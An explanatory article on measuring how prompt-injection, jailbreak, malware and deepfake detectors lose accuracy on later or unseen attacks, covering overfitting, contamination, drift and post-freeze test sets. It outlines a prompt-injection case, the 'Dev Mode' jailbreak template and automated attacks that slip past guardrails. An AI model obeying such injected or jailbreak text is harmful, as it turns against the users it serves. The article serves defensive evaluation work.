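# Temporal holdouts and post-publication test sets for attack detectors

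## What a detector benchmark measures and how its score becomes inflated

An attack detector is a classifier that labels an input as an attack or as benign. The input can be a message to a chatbot, a program file, a photograph or a video. Developers usually rate a detector on a benchmark, a published collection of labelled attacks and harmless inputs with an agreed scoring method. Detectors tend to do better on the benchmark than on attacks that appear afterwards, so testers also try them on attacks the developers did not have. A temporal holdout is a test set in which every example is later than every training example. A stricter kind, the post-freeze set, contains only attacks that first came to light after the developers stopped changing the detector.

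### Attacks, detectors and thresholds

Prompt injection hides an instruction in material that a language model reads on someone's behalf. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks for the details of a laptop, and the shopping tool returns a product record that contains, instead of a description, a request to email the user's Google search history to a stranger.

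In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk the model out of its safety training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces "Dev Mode v2", the most popular entry on the website JailbreakChat on one day in June 2023. The user tells ChatGPT to answer in a supposed developer mode and fills in a blank at the end with any question. One template can therefore produce any number of prompts. Prompts that share a template or technique form an attack family, and a detector tends to catch or miss members of a family together.

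Malware is software that harms the person who runs it, such as an Android app that poses as a torch and copies the phone's address book to a remote server. The standard example for AI-generated images is the face swap. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) swapped the faces of paid, consenting actors and asked contestants to tell the altered clips from the untouched ones.

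Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score is above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes which inputs are flagged, as retraining does, so "detector" here means the classifier together with its threshold.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 200 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
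|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign inputs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 1%, and depends heavily on which benign inputs the tester picked. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes one public set, NotInject, which consists of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. A detector that reacts to single words will do badly on it.

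Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks, here 180 of 190, or about 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, here 0.92. Both depend on the mix of attacks and benign inputs. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks, and the same detector flags 900 of them along with 9,990 harmless inputs. Precision falls to about 8% and F1 to about 0.15. Attacks can be even rarer in practice. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake.

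Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, it is useful for comparing methods but a poor guide to how a detector will perform at the one threshold its operator uses. The miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more practical. Piet and colleagues, for example, report that PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, misses 13.1% of their jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate.

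### Splitting the data

Developers fit the detector on training data, use validation data to choose between versions and set the threshold, and keep test data for the final estimate of performance. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace what may be the first split into training and test data to Woody Bledsoe's work on reading handwritten characters by machine. Bledsoe trained on the handwriting of 40 people and tested on that of ten others, so no test character came from a writer in the training data.

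Many detector evaluations test on data from the same sources as the training data. In cross-validation, developers split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test set. If they shuffle the data first, examples from every source end up in both the training and test sets. Fomin pooled 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, and his classifier had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 when he held out one whole dataset at a time. Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising their source. A separate classifier that Fomin trained identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time.

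Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found the same kind of shortcut in Android malware detection. The well-known method DREBIN detected 96% of the malware when benign apps came from Google Play and malware came from Chinese app markets, but only 85% when the malware also came from Google Play. In the first test, the Play store's web address was among the five strongest signs of a benign app. Accuracy, the share of all apps labelled correctly, fell by only 1.4 points, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the drop in detection.

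### Three causes of an inflated score

Shortcuts are present in the data no matter who uses it. A fixed public corpus is a published, unchanging set of labelled attacks and benign inputs that anyone can train on or tune against. It has further problems that get worse as it is used more and as it ages.

**Benchmark overfitting** occurs when developers make choices to raise the score on one test set and those choices do not help on new data. It can happen without cheating. If a team tries forty settings and keeps the one with the best test score, part of its lead is luck. Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, describe an extreme case from HiggsML, a particle-physics contest with a public leaderboard and a private test set for the final ranking. One entrant wrote a script that resubmitted his model five times a day, the platform's limit, with slightly altered parameters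 each time. He finished first on the public leaderboard and seventh on the private one. The organisers' standard channels did not detect the script, which became known because he had described it on his blog.

Data snooping, the use of information that would not be available in practice, is common in security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least some data snooping in 73% of them. One form is tuning a threshold on the test data.

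How much this inflates scores is less certain. Hardt and Recht discuss replications in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, which is evidence against years of overfitting as the main cause of the drop. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the ranking of detectors in a recent contest hardly changed between the public test set and a private one. But entrants had little chance to overfit, because they saw the public test set 24 hours before the deadline and could submit only once. Every score could also have fallen without changing the ranking.

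**Contamination** is the presence of test examples, or near copies of them, in the training data of the detector or of its base model, the general-purpose model on which the developers built it. The public Drebin malware collection holds 5,560 malicious apps from only 179 families, about 31 per family. A random split will put near-identical apps from the same family in both the training and test sets, and *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets* (2021) concludes from experiments on the collection that such apps cause detectors to be overrated. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) adds that large groups of copies also skew the training itself, because a model can reach high accuracy by learning those groups and neglecting the rare kinds.

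Contamination is likely in detectors built on language models, but it is hard to prove. *Gate AI* (2026) names three public prompt-injection datasets that "almost certainly" sit in the pretraining data of any modern detector of this type. It infers this from how widely the datasets are indexed on the web, without an inspection of the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that screen prompts for harm. It reports a 57.2% drop on novel prompts and suggests contamination as a possible reason, though the novel prompts may just have been harder.

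**Drift** is change over time in the attacks or benign inputs that a detector meets. The original score may have been accurate when it was measured. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dating from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data. Without retraining, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The timeline is partly reconstructed. For attacks from JailbreakChat, they drew each day's sample in proportion to users' votes on the site, so the size of the rise depends on how well votes reflect actual use.

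### Four kinds of check

A tester who suspects that a detector's public score is inflated can compare it with the detector's score on other data. The causes this comparison can expose depend on how old those data are, who supplied them and who has had access to them.

| Check | Benchmark overfitting | Contamination | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal holdout cut from existing data | Not if developers could see the later part | In part | Yes, within the dates covered |
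| Post-freeze set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Held-back set | Yes, while it stays secret | Yes, if its contents were never public | Only if its attacks postdate the training data |
| Outside submissions | Yes, if new | Yes, if new | Only if recent |

The 2023 jailbreak data are a temporal holdout made by splitting existing data. Such a split takes little work and shows drift well. But anyone who builds a detector on that dataset today can read December's attacks before training on February's, and may choose the features, model size or threshold accordingly. Splitting by date doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't help with the base model, whose pretraining data may include all of 2023's jailbreaks. Arp and colleagues describe a related problem with well-known datasets in general. As the characteristics of these datasets become common knowledge, researchers unintentionally build that knowledge into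 new methods. They recommend adding experiments on more recent data.

A post-freeze set closes these gaps by including only attacks first seen after a freeze date. Nothing that affects the detector's output may change after that date, so the developers cannot have tuned on these attacks, and no training run can have included them. The score combines the effects of all three causes, so a drop does not by itself show which one is responsible. An attack first seen after the freeze date can be an old template with a few words changed, and a set full of those will inflate the detector's score. *Gate AI* lists a test on attack patterns newer than the base models' training data among its follow-up work.

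A held-back set is a test set whose contents the organisers withhold from detector builders, whatever its date. In Dolhansky and colleagues' contest, 2,114 teams competed without access to either of two test sets, the second of which decided the result. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes a later contest for synthetic video detectors in which the public leaderboard covered 6 of the 13 video generators and the final ranking covered all 13, so a detector fitted to those six would do worse in the final ranking.

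Keeping a test set secret has limits. Half of the deciding clips in Dolhansky and colleagues' contest came from the internet, where anyone could have found them. The organisers anticipated some of this and stamped the logo of a deepfake YouTube channel onto benign clips only, to catch models that had overfitted to YouTube material against the rules. Each reported score also reveals a little about the hidden set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that by 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. A hidden set also becomes outdated, so even a perfect score on face swaps held back since 2020 cannot show how a detector handles this year's.

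Outside submissions are attacks from people independent of the detector's builders, gathered through a contest or bounty, for example. They can include attacks the builders may not have thought of. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports on a competition in which 11 teams made deepfakes while others built detectors. Most of the detectors had a higher miss rate than false-alarm rate, which the organisers took as a sign that unseen types of fake often go undetected. An outside attack isn't necessarily new, because a bounty hunter can submit a jailbreak from 2023. A contest that opens after the freeze date, rejects known attacks and keeps its entries private produces a test set that is post-freeze, held back and from outside.

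## Why unseen data gives a stronger check

A detection rate on a test set estimates the rate on a much larger supply of attacks, most of which the tester will never see. If the developers finished the detector without knowing the test attacks, basic probability formulas give the likely size of the error. Those formulas no longer hold if the developers used the test attacks to choose the detector, and the measured rate will then usually be too high.

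### A fixed detector and fresh attacks

A detector that will not be changed again has a true detection rate p on any one source of attacks, such as the jailbreaks that users report to a particular company. If a tester draws n attacks at random from that source, nothing about the detector depends on which attacks were drawn, so it detects each one with the same probability p, independently of the others. The share it detects is therefore an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that it equals p on average, though a single score can be high or low by luck.

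The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true rate of 90% and 1,000 attacks it is 0.95 percentage points, and about 95% of such tests will give a score within 1.9 points of the truth. The formula needs p, which the tester doesn't know. Hoeffding's inequality, which Hardt and Recht use to analyse test scores, gets round this with a bound that holds whatever p is. In its two-sided form:

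P(|score − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

With 1,000 attacks, the right-hand side is 5% when t is 4.3 points, so the score will be within 4.3 points of the true rate at least 95 times in 100. With 10,000 attacks, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. The bound is looser than a margin based on the standard error because it has to cover the worst case, a true rate of 50%. It doesn't depend on the detector's size or design, so it is the same for a large language model as for a list of forbidden words.

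A perfect score allows a tighter bound on the miss rate. Hardt and Recht show that if the true miss rate is above ε, the chance of catching all n attacks is at most exp(−εn). A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of catching 300 out of 300 attacks.

This check applies only to the source that supplied the attacks. A good result on one company's jailbreak reports doesn't guarantee a good result on another company's, or on next year's. The attacks also have to be independent of one another, which isn't the case when they share a template.

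A random tenth of an old dataset would work just as well as later data for estimating performance on that dataset's source, provided that nobody had used it in any way. But outsiders can rarely verify this, and developers may not know it themselves if their base model was trained on a large scrape of the web. Attacks that really did first appear after the freeze date can't have been used to develop the detector.

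### What picking the winner does to a score

Suppose the developers have 100 candidate detectors, each with a true detection rate of exactly 90%. They run all of them on the same 1,000 attacks and publish the one with the highest score. If the candidates make their errors independently, the 100 scores scatter around 90% with a standard error of 0.95 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the centre, so the winner scores about 92.4%. On 1,000 new attacks from the same source, it will score about 90%, an apparent drop of 2.4 points even though the detector hasn't changed.

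Each of the 100 scores was unbiased on its own, but the developers picked the winner partly because it was lucky on these particular attacks. Its results on them can therefore no longer be treated as fair trials with a 90% chance of success. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who called the general problem "training on the testing data" and noted that it often goes unnoticed until someone obtains new test samples.

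Hoeffding's inequality can be extended to cover all the candidates at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of 100 scores is far off is at most 100 times the chance for a single score. In the example, this widens the 95% margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points. The margin grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Even with 10,000 equally good candidates, the winner's expected score would be below 94%.

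Selection of this kind can therefore explain a drop of a few points on a test set of this size, but not a fall from 95% to 45%. Contamination, shortcuts in the data or a change in the attacks are more likely causes of a fall that large. In practice, selection often has a smaller effect than in the example, because candidates tend to be variants of one design and fail on the same attacks. If the scores of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's expected lead halves to about 1.2 points.

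The inflation is larger on small test sets. With 100 attacks instead of 1,000, the best of 100 independent candidates scores nearly 97%. The calculation also assumes that developers use the scores only to pick the highest. Someone who repeatedly queries a hidden test set and uses the answers to build a new model can inflate a score much further.

### How much overfitting researchers have found

Since about 2019, several groups have measured how far heavy reuse of a test set inflates scores. Their experiments did not use attack detectors, but are the best evidence on reuse in general.

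Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications mentioned earlier in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Researchers had tuned image classifiers against both test sets for almost ten years. The team collected new images from the original sources, an archive of tiny images for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they used photos uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the labels. The new test sets contain 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

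Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, chance in sampling explains at most about one point of the drop, so either the models had overfitted to the old images or the new images were harder.

To tell whether overfitting or harder images caused the loss, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models lost less accuracy, even though their developers had had more years of published scores to learn from and so more chance to overfit. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The researchers concluded that harder images caused most of the loss, but conceded that their method would miss overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

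They also showed that a new test set can easily turn out harder or easier than intended. They built three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correct labels, but varied how readily Mechanical Turk workers had recognised the objects. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version meant to match it, 3.2 points lower for a version with clearer images, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the clearest images.

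A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, but with only about ten workers per image, that share is a noisy measurement. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and matching the few that show ten heads to rigged coins that always land heads. Similarly, some of the confusing Flickr images got in because they happened to get high ratings. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image, average acceptance was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

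So most of the best-known performance drop on a fresh test set came from how the researchers selected the examples. Someone collecting new attacks to test a detector can make the same mistake, for instance by keeping only the ones a reviewer found clever.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem by using test sets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into one part for the public leaderboard and one for the final ranking. Both parts come from the same source, so a consistent gap between the two scores points to overfitting.

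The team examined 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always agreed closely, even in a contest with 35,247 submissions. In the four most popular accuracy contests, the two scores differed by about a point at most even for entries in the top tenth of the public ranking, which should have been the most overfitted. In one of these contests, the private scores of those entries were higher. A more sensitive statistical test found more discrepancies than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but its effect on scores was small.

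Five of the accuracy contests had larger average gaps. The one with the largest gap had a split that was not properly random. Three others had very small test sets, with 90 to 209 examples in one part. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, all brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse.

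These results also help in judging how serious the HiggsML episode was. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a sharp peak in that entrant's public scores that does not appear in his private ones, which is clearly overfitting. But the leading entries were close together, so a small drop in score could move an entrant down several places. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more critical of the platform and warns that entrants can easily fit their models to a public leaderboard. Some of its examples are the contests with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, so they show that serious overfitting happens but not how often.

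### When the test questions are in the training data

Kaggle's entrants never saw the test labels, but language models may have been trained on both the questions and the answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public benchmark of school mathematics. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models. The team kept the difficulty comparable by matching the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8k.

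They then checked in several ways whether the new problems matched the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, annotators picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets. A newer model's lower score on the new set was therefore unlikely to come from harder questions.

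Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse in almost every version and size, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the old test problems, a sign of memorisation. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger drops, but this likelihood explained only about a third of the variation (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

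However, a model could memorise benchmark problems and still be able to solve new ones. Phi-2, a small model that scored 6% lower on the new problems, still solved more than half of them. Mistral's largest model showed no sign of overfitting, although its smaller models did. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral had kept the benchmark out of only the largest model's training data. They favour the explanation that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has also seen the answers.

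### The case against bothering

Together, these studies give serious reason to doubt that a post-freeze test is worth the effort. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper in favour of contests, describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that years of benchmark reuse had caused little overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable at all.

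A detector developer could also argue that collecting and labelling new attacks takes months, and that the new set will have its own biases. In the ImageNet case, those biases were larger than any overfitting the new set could have revealed. The developer could add that if the public benchmark already ranks detectors in the right order, a buyer can use it to pick the best one.

The objection is right for a large test set that was split at random from a stable source and whose labels no developer has seen. A new set would then mostly confirm the old score to within a point or so. Public corpora of attacks seldom meet those conditions. Even where the ranking holds, scores can fall. The ImageNet models kept almost the same order while losing more than ten points each. Someone deciding whether to rely on a detector needs to know how many attacks will get through, as well as how it ranks.

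### What is different about attack detectors

Attack corpora are often small. Piet and colleagues' jailbreaks and the malicious apps in the Drebin collection each number well under 10,000. Benign inputs don't make up the difference, because the detection rate depends on the attacks alone. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting on small samples even under the Ladder, a leaderboard method designed to limit what entrants learn from repeated scoring. The ARC Prize is an extreme case of reusing a small test set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* mentions 10,000 scores on the prize's 100 private tasks. For those numbers, the union bound gives a 95% margin of about 25 points, even on the generous assumption that no entrant learned anything from earlier scores.

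When attacks share templates, a corpus provides fewer independent trials than it has attacks. Suppose the 1,000 attacks in the best-of-100 example come from 50 templates with 20 variants each, and a detector always catches or misses all the variants of a template together. The test then has only 50 independent trials. The standard error rises from 0.95 to 4.2 points, and the best of 100 equally good candidates scores nearly 99%. On attacks from new templates, that candidate scores about 90%. Real families are rarely so uniform, but the brain recordings from seven people caused trouble on Kaggle for much the same reason. By the same reasoning, Drebin's 5,560 apps from 179 families could amount to as few as 179 independent trials.

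Templates also limit what we can learn about detectors from the Kaggle study. A random split of an attack corpus puts variants of the same template in both the public and the private part. A detector that has learned those templates and little else will do equally well on both, and its matching scores will look like proof that it hasn't overfitted. The weakness shows only on attacks from templates that neither part contains.

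Developers can also train on the benchmark itself. A team that wants the best possible detector has good reason to train on every known attack, but doing so spoils the benchmark as a test. GSM1k is the closest of the three experiments to this situation, but it is only a rough guide to how far a detector's score might fall on new attacks. A model that has memorised some answers to school arithmetic problems can still solve new ones because the same rules apply, whereas a new attack may have little in common with the old ones except its purpose.

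The largest difference is that attackers react to detectors, whereas people did not change the photographs they took in response to ImageNet classifiers. Recht and colleagues stress that their models lost accuracy even though nobody was trying to fool them. When a model refuses a jailbreak prompt, the attacker rewrites it, tries again and shares whatever works. The attacks in circulation a few months after a detector's release have therefore gone through a kind of selection for evading it or similar detectors.

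Unlike an older test set, one collected after the detector is frozen reflects changes in attackers' behavior up to the date collection ends. Hoeffding's bound then applies to attackers' behavior during the collection period, and the guarantee weakens as that behavior changes.

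## How much detectors lose on unseen and later attacks

In published tests on unfamiliar data, attack detectors lost between about one percentage point and their entire score. Some tests used attacks newer than the training data, while others used attacks from a different source or prompts the tester had just written. At least one used inputs the detector was probably never meant to flag.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

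The miss rate of an ageing detector on the 2023 jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. How well this reflects real use depends on how Piet and colleagues dated and sampled the attacks.

They started from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat and kept 76 templates that work in a single message and leave a blank for the harmful question. They treated the day a template received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the day it appeared, and ignored earlier votes. For each day from late February to late December, they drew ten templates at random. About half the draws imitate novices, who tend to pick the templates with the most votes overall, and the rest imitate experienced users, who pick the templates gaining votes fastest. This gave 3,000 attacks, an average of about 40 per template.

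Another 900 or so jailbreak templates came from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were unreliable, so the team kept only about a third of the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks after keyword searches and relabelling by hand. Many of the rejected prompts were long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content, which nobody could reuse for a different request. The team then filled the blank in each template with a different harmful question, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising the questions.

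The benign prompts are real requests to a public chatbot from the same months. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the team had a language model answer every request, read the 1,200 prompts that led to toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreaks that failed against that model could still be in the data, labeled as benign.

The detector is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which the team fine-tuned on the first month's prompts. They report miss rates of 2.0%, about 4% and 5.5% for it, which refer to different periods and thresholds:

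| Detector and period | Miss rate at 1% false alarms | Miss rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained, whole period | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Never retrained, last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly, whole period | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly, last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The rise from 0.2% to 5.5% is measured at the stricter false-alarm rate, from the beginning of the period to the end. The whole-period figures are lower because they include the early months, when the detector did well. The last-month figures come from a single training run and few attacks. An average month has about 390 attacks, so 5.5% is about 21 prompts, which could all be copies of one or two templates.

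Weekly retraining removed almost all of the loss without any new human labels. Each week, the team used the current detector to label that week's prompts, then retrained it on all the data so far as if those labels were correct. This worked as well as retraining with true labels. The method works only if each week's attacks look enough like earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly. It also needs enough human-labelled data to start with. When the team started with one week of it instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the 2.0% for a detector they never retrained.

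Of the three causes of inflation, this design isolates drift best. The detector and the data sources stay the same from month to month, so overfitting to a test set would not explain why the detector gets worse. Researchers had already seen similar declines in malware detectors.

The size of the decline is less certain. Dating templates by their peak may exaggerate it, because a jailbreak already in use in February but most popular in June counts as new in June. The detector never trains on that example, though a real developer would have had it. Two other features of the test probably make the decline look smaller. Llama 3.2 came out in 2024, so its pretraining data may include jailbreaks from throughout 2023. The people who wrote these jailbreaks were also trying to get past chatbots such as ChatGPT and didn't know about this detector.

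### New techniques and new image generators

Piet and colleagues also tested their weekly-retrained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that do not appear in their dataset. Both use a computer search to find text that makes a model comply when combined with a harmful request. The detector, which had caught 99.8% of the human-written jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, caught 12% of the 1,200 GCG prompts and 9% of the 1,600 AutoDAN prompts the team generated.

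The loss occurred because these attacks looked nothing like the training data, not because of their date. GCG became public in July 2023, in the middle of the period the dataset covers. A split by date shows a loss this large only if a new technique falls after the split date.

A second method in the same study did better because it ignores wording. It takes a prompt that drew a harmful answer, replaces the harmful question with ten others, and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. However, it caught only 81.5% of the human-written jailbreaks, partly because it is designed to find attacks that succeed.

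Image detectors also lose most when the technology changes. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 image generators in order of release, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to two versions of FLUX in August 2024, and divides them into nine groups of four. The team trained a detector on the first group and tested it on the second, then added the second group to the training data and tested on the third, and so on. Each generator supplied 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, and the team added an equal number of real photographs.

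The team tried twelve versions of this, combining three pretrained vision models with different ways of training them and of fitting images to their input size. Averaged over all the steps, the best version had an AUC of 0.94 on the next group of generators, and the worst had 0.69. Accuracy ranged from 63% to 85%. Larger models lost less, as did models the team retrained in full instead of only adding a final layer.

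Detector performance dropped noticeably at two points. The smaller drop came with a group of generators from late 2021 that included early diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Most earlier generators in the list were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to fool a built-in detector. The larger drop came with the group containing the first versions of Stable Diffusion, even though the training data already included Latent Diffusion, the research model on which Stable Diffusion is based. The detectors largely recovered once the training data included the new generators.

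The test measures drift, but it may be contaminated. The vision models were pretrained on web images, which may include output from generators that the early steps treat as future ones. The dates are also those of the generators rather than the images. Researchers made the images for their own collections, and a detector might do worse on images that people have edited, compressed and shared, although the team imitated some of this processing.

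### Images in circulation

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on images posted on the social network X. They collected 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 that had Community Notes, which are explanations that volunteers attach to misleading posts. For comparison, they took the same number of real photographs posted with misleading captions, matched by year.

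They ran three specialised detectors and three general models that can interpret images, all without further training. Detection rates fell for every one of them between early 2023 and late 2025:

| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

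False-alarm rates stayed fairly stable. They would have fallen too if the detectors had only become less inclined to flag images, so the detectors had become worse at telling the two kinds of image apart. They were not very good at this to begin with. False-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 31% over the whole period, far too high for an operator who wants to block images automatically.

RINE came out in 2024, so the images from 2025 are close to a post-freeze set for it. Its fall of 35 points is therefore strong evidence that detectors become outdated, but it doesn't show whether the later images are merely unfamiliar to RINE or harder for any detector. Grok 4.1 Fast also caught fewer of the later images, even though it dates from late 2025 and is newer than nearly all of them. This suggests that part of the decline comes from improvements in image generators, which would make their output harder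 for even a newly trained detector to recognise.

The older images may also have been easier because general models had already trained on some of them. Chrysidis and colleagues note that these models learn from large collections of web data, which could include some of the test images. This overlap would raise the early scores most if older images had had more time to spread online.

The labels are also uncertain. The team assigned them using keyword searches of the notes and Gemma 3, which read both the notes and the posts. They also tested Gemma 3 as a detector, without the notes, so its high detection rate may partly reflect agreement with its own labels. When the team checked by hand 100 of the images labelled AI-generated, they agreed with 91 of the labels. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain a fall of 35 points, but could explain part of it if errors became more common over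 time. The test also leaves out fakes that no volunteer noticed, which are probably among the hardest to detect.

### A change of source

A detector can also do worse on attacks that are no newer than its training data. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

His classifier assigns a weight to each part of a language model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt. The gap was 8.4 points with Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models he tested in full. Ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 for all four and did not indicate which would do worst on a new source.

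The likely explanation is that detectors take the shortcut mentioned earlier and recognise a prompt's source. For example, a classifier trained on Fomin's data can learn to treat office emails as harmless and elaborate role-play as malicious. These associations are useless or misleading on a new source, because an attacker can hide an injection in an ordinary-looking email.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. He took the 50 features with the most influence on the classifier and checked how their weights changed when he left out each dataset. A feature that captures something common to many attacks should keep its weight. Fourteen of the 50 lost at least half their weight when he left out one of the datasets, and one kept only 3%.

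But deleting those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he found cause the gap. Removing whatever most clearly identified the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, so information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious. None of the seven standard corrections he tried came close to closing the gap.

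Fomin found a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of attacks and benign prompts, so datasets that contain only one or the other don't fully explain the gap. The average gap was smaller partly because some benign datasets were easy under either method.

An average is also a poor predictor of accuracy on any particular new source. For six datasets with their own test data, Fomin compared the classifier's accuracy with and without training on that dataset. Leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. Without training on InjecAgent, the dataset with the laptop example, the classifier caught 99% of its attacks when it used Llama and none when it used a small Qwen model.

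Leaving a dataset out of training measures how much a detector depends on its training sources, including their format and writing style as well as their types of attack. It doesn't measure drift over time, because the omitted dataset may be older than the rest. Nor does it rule out contamination, because the pretraining data for Fomin's base model could have included any of these public datasets. The test can also understate the loss on a new kind of source if the omitted dataset was built in a similar way to the others.

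### Newly written prompts

Testing on newly written prompts avoids the contamination problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested its ten guardrails, which are models that screen prompts, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones that its author wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones, which is the 57-point drop mentioned earlier. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

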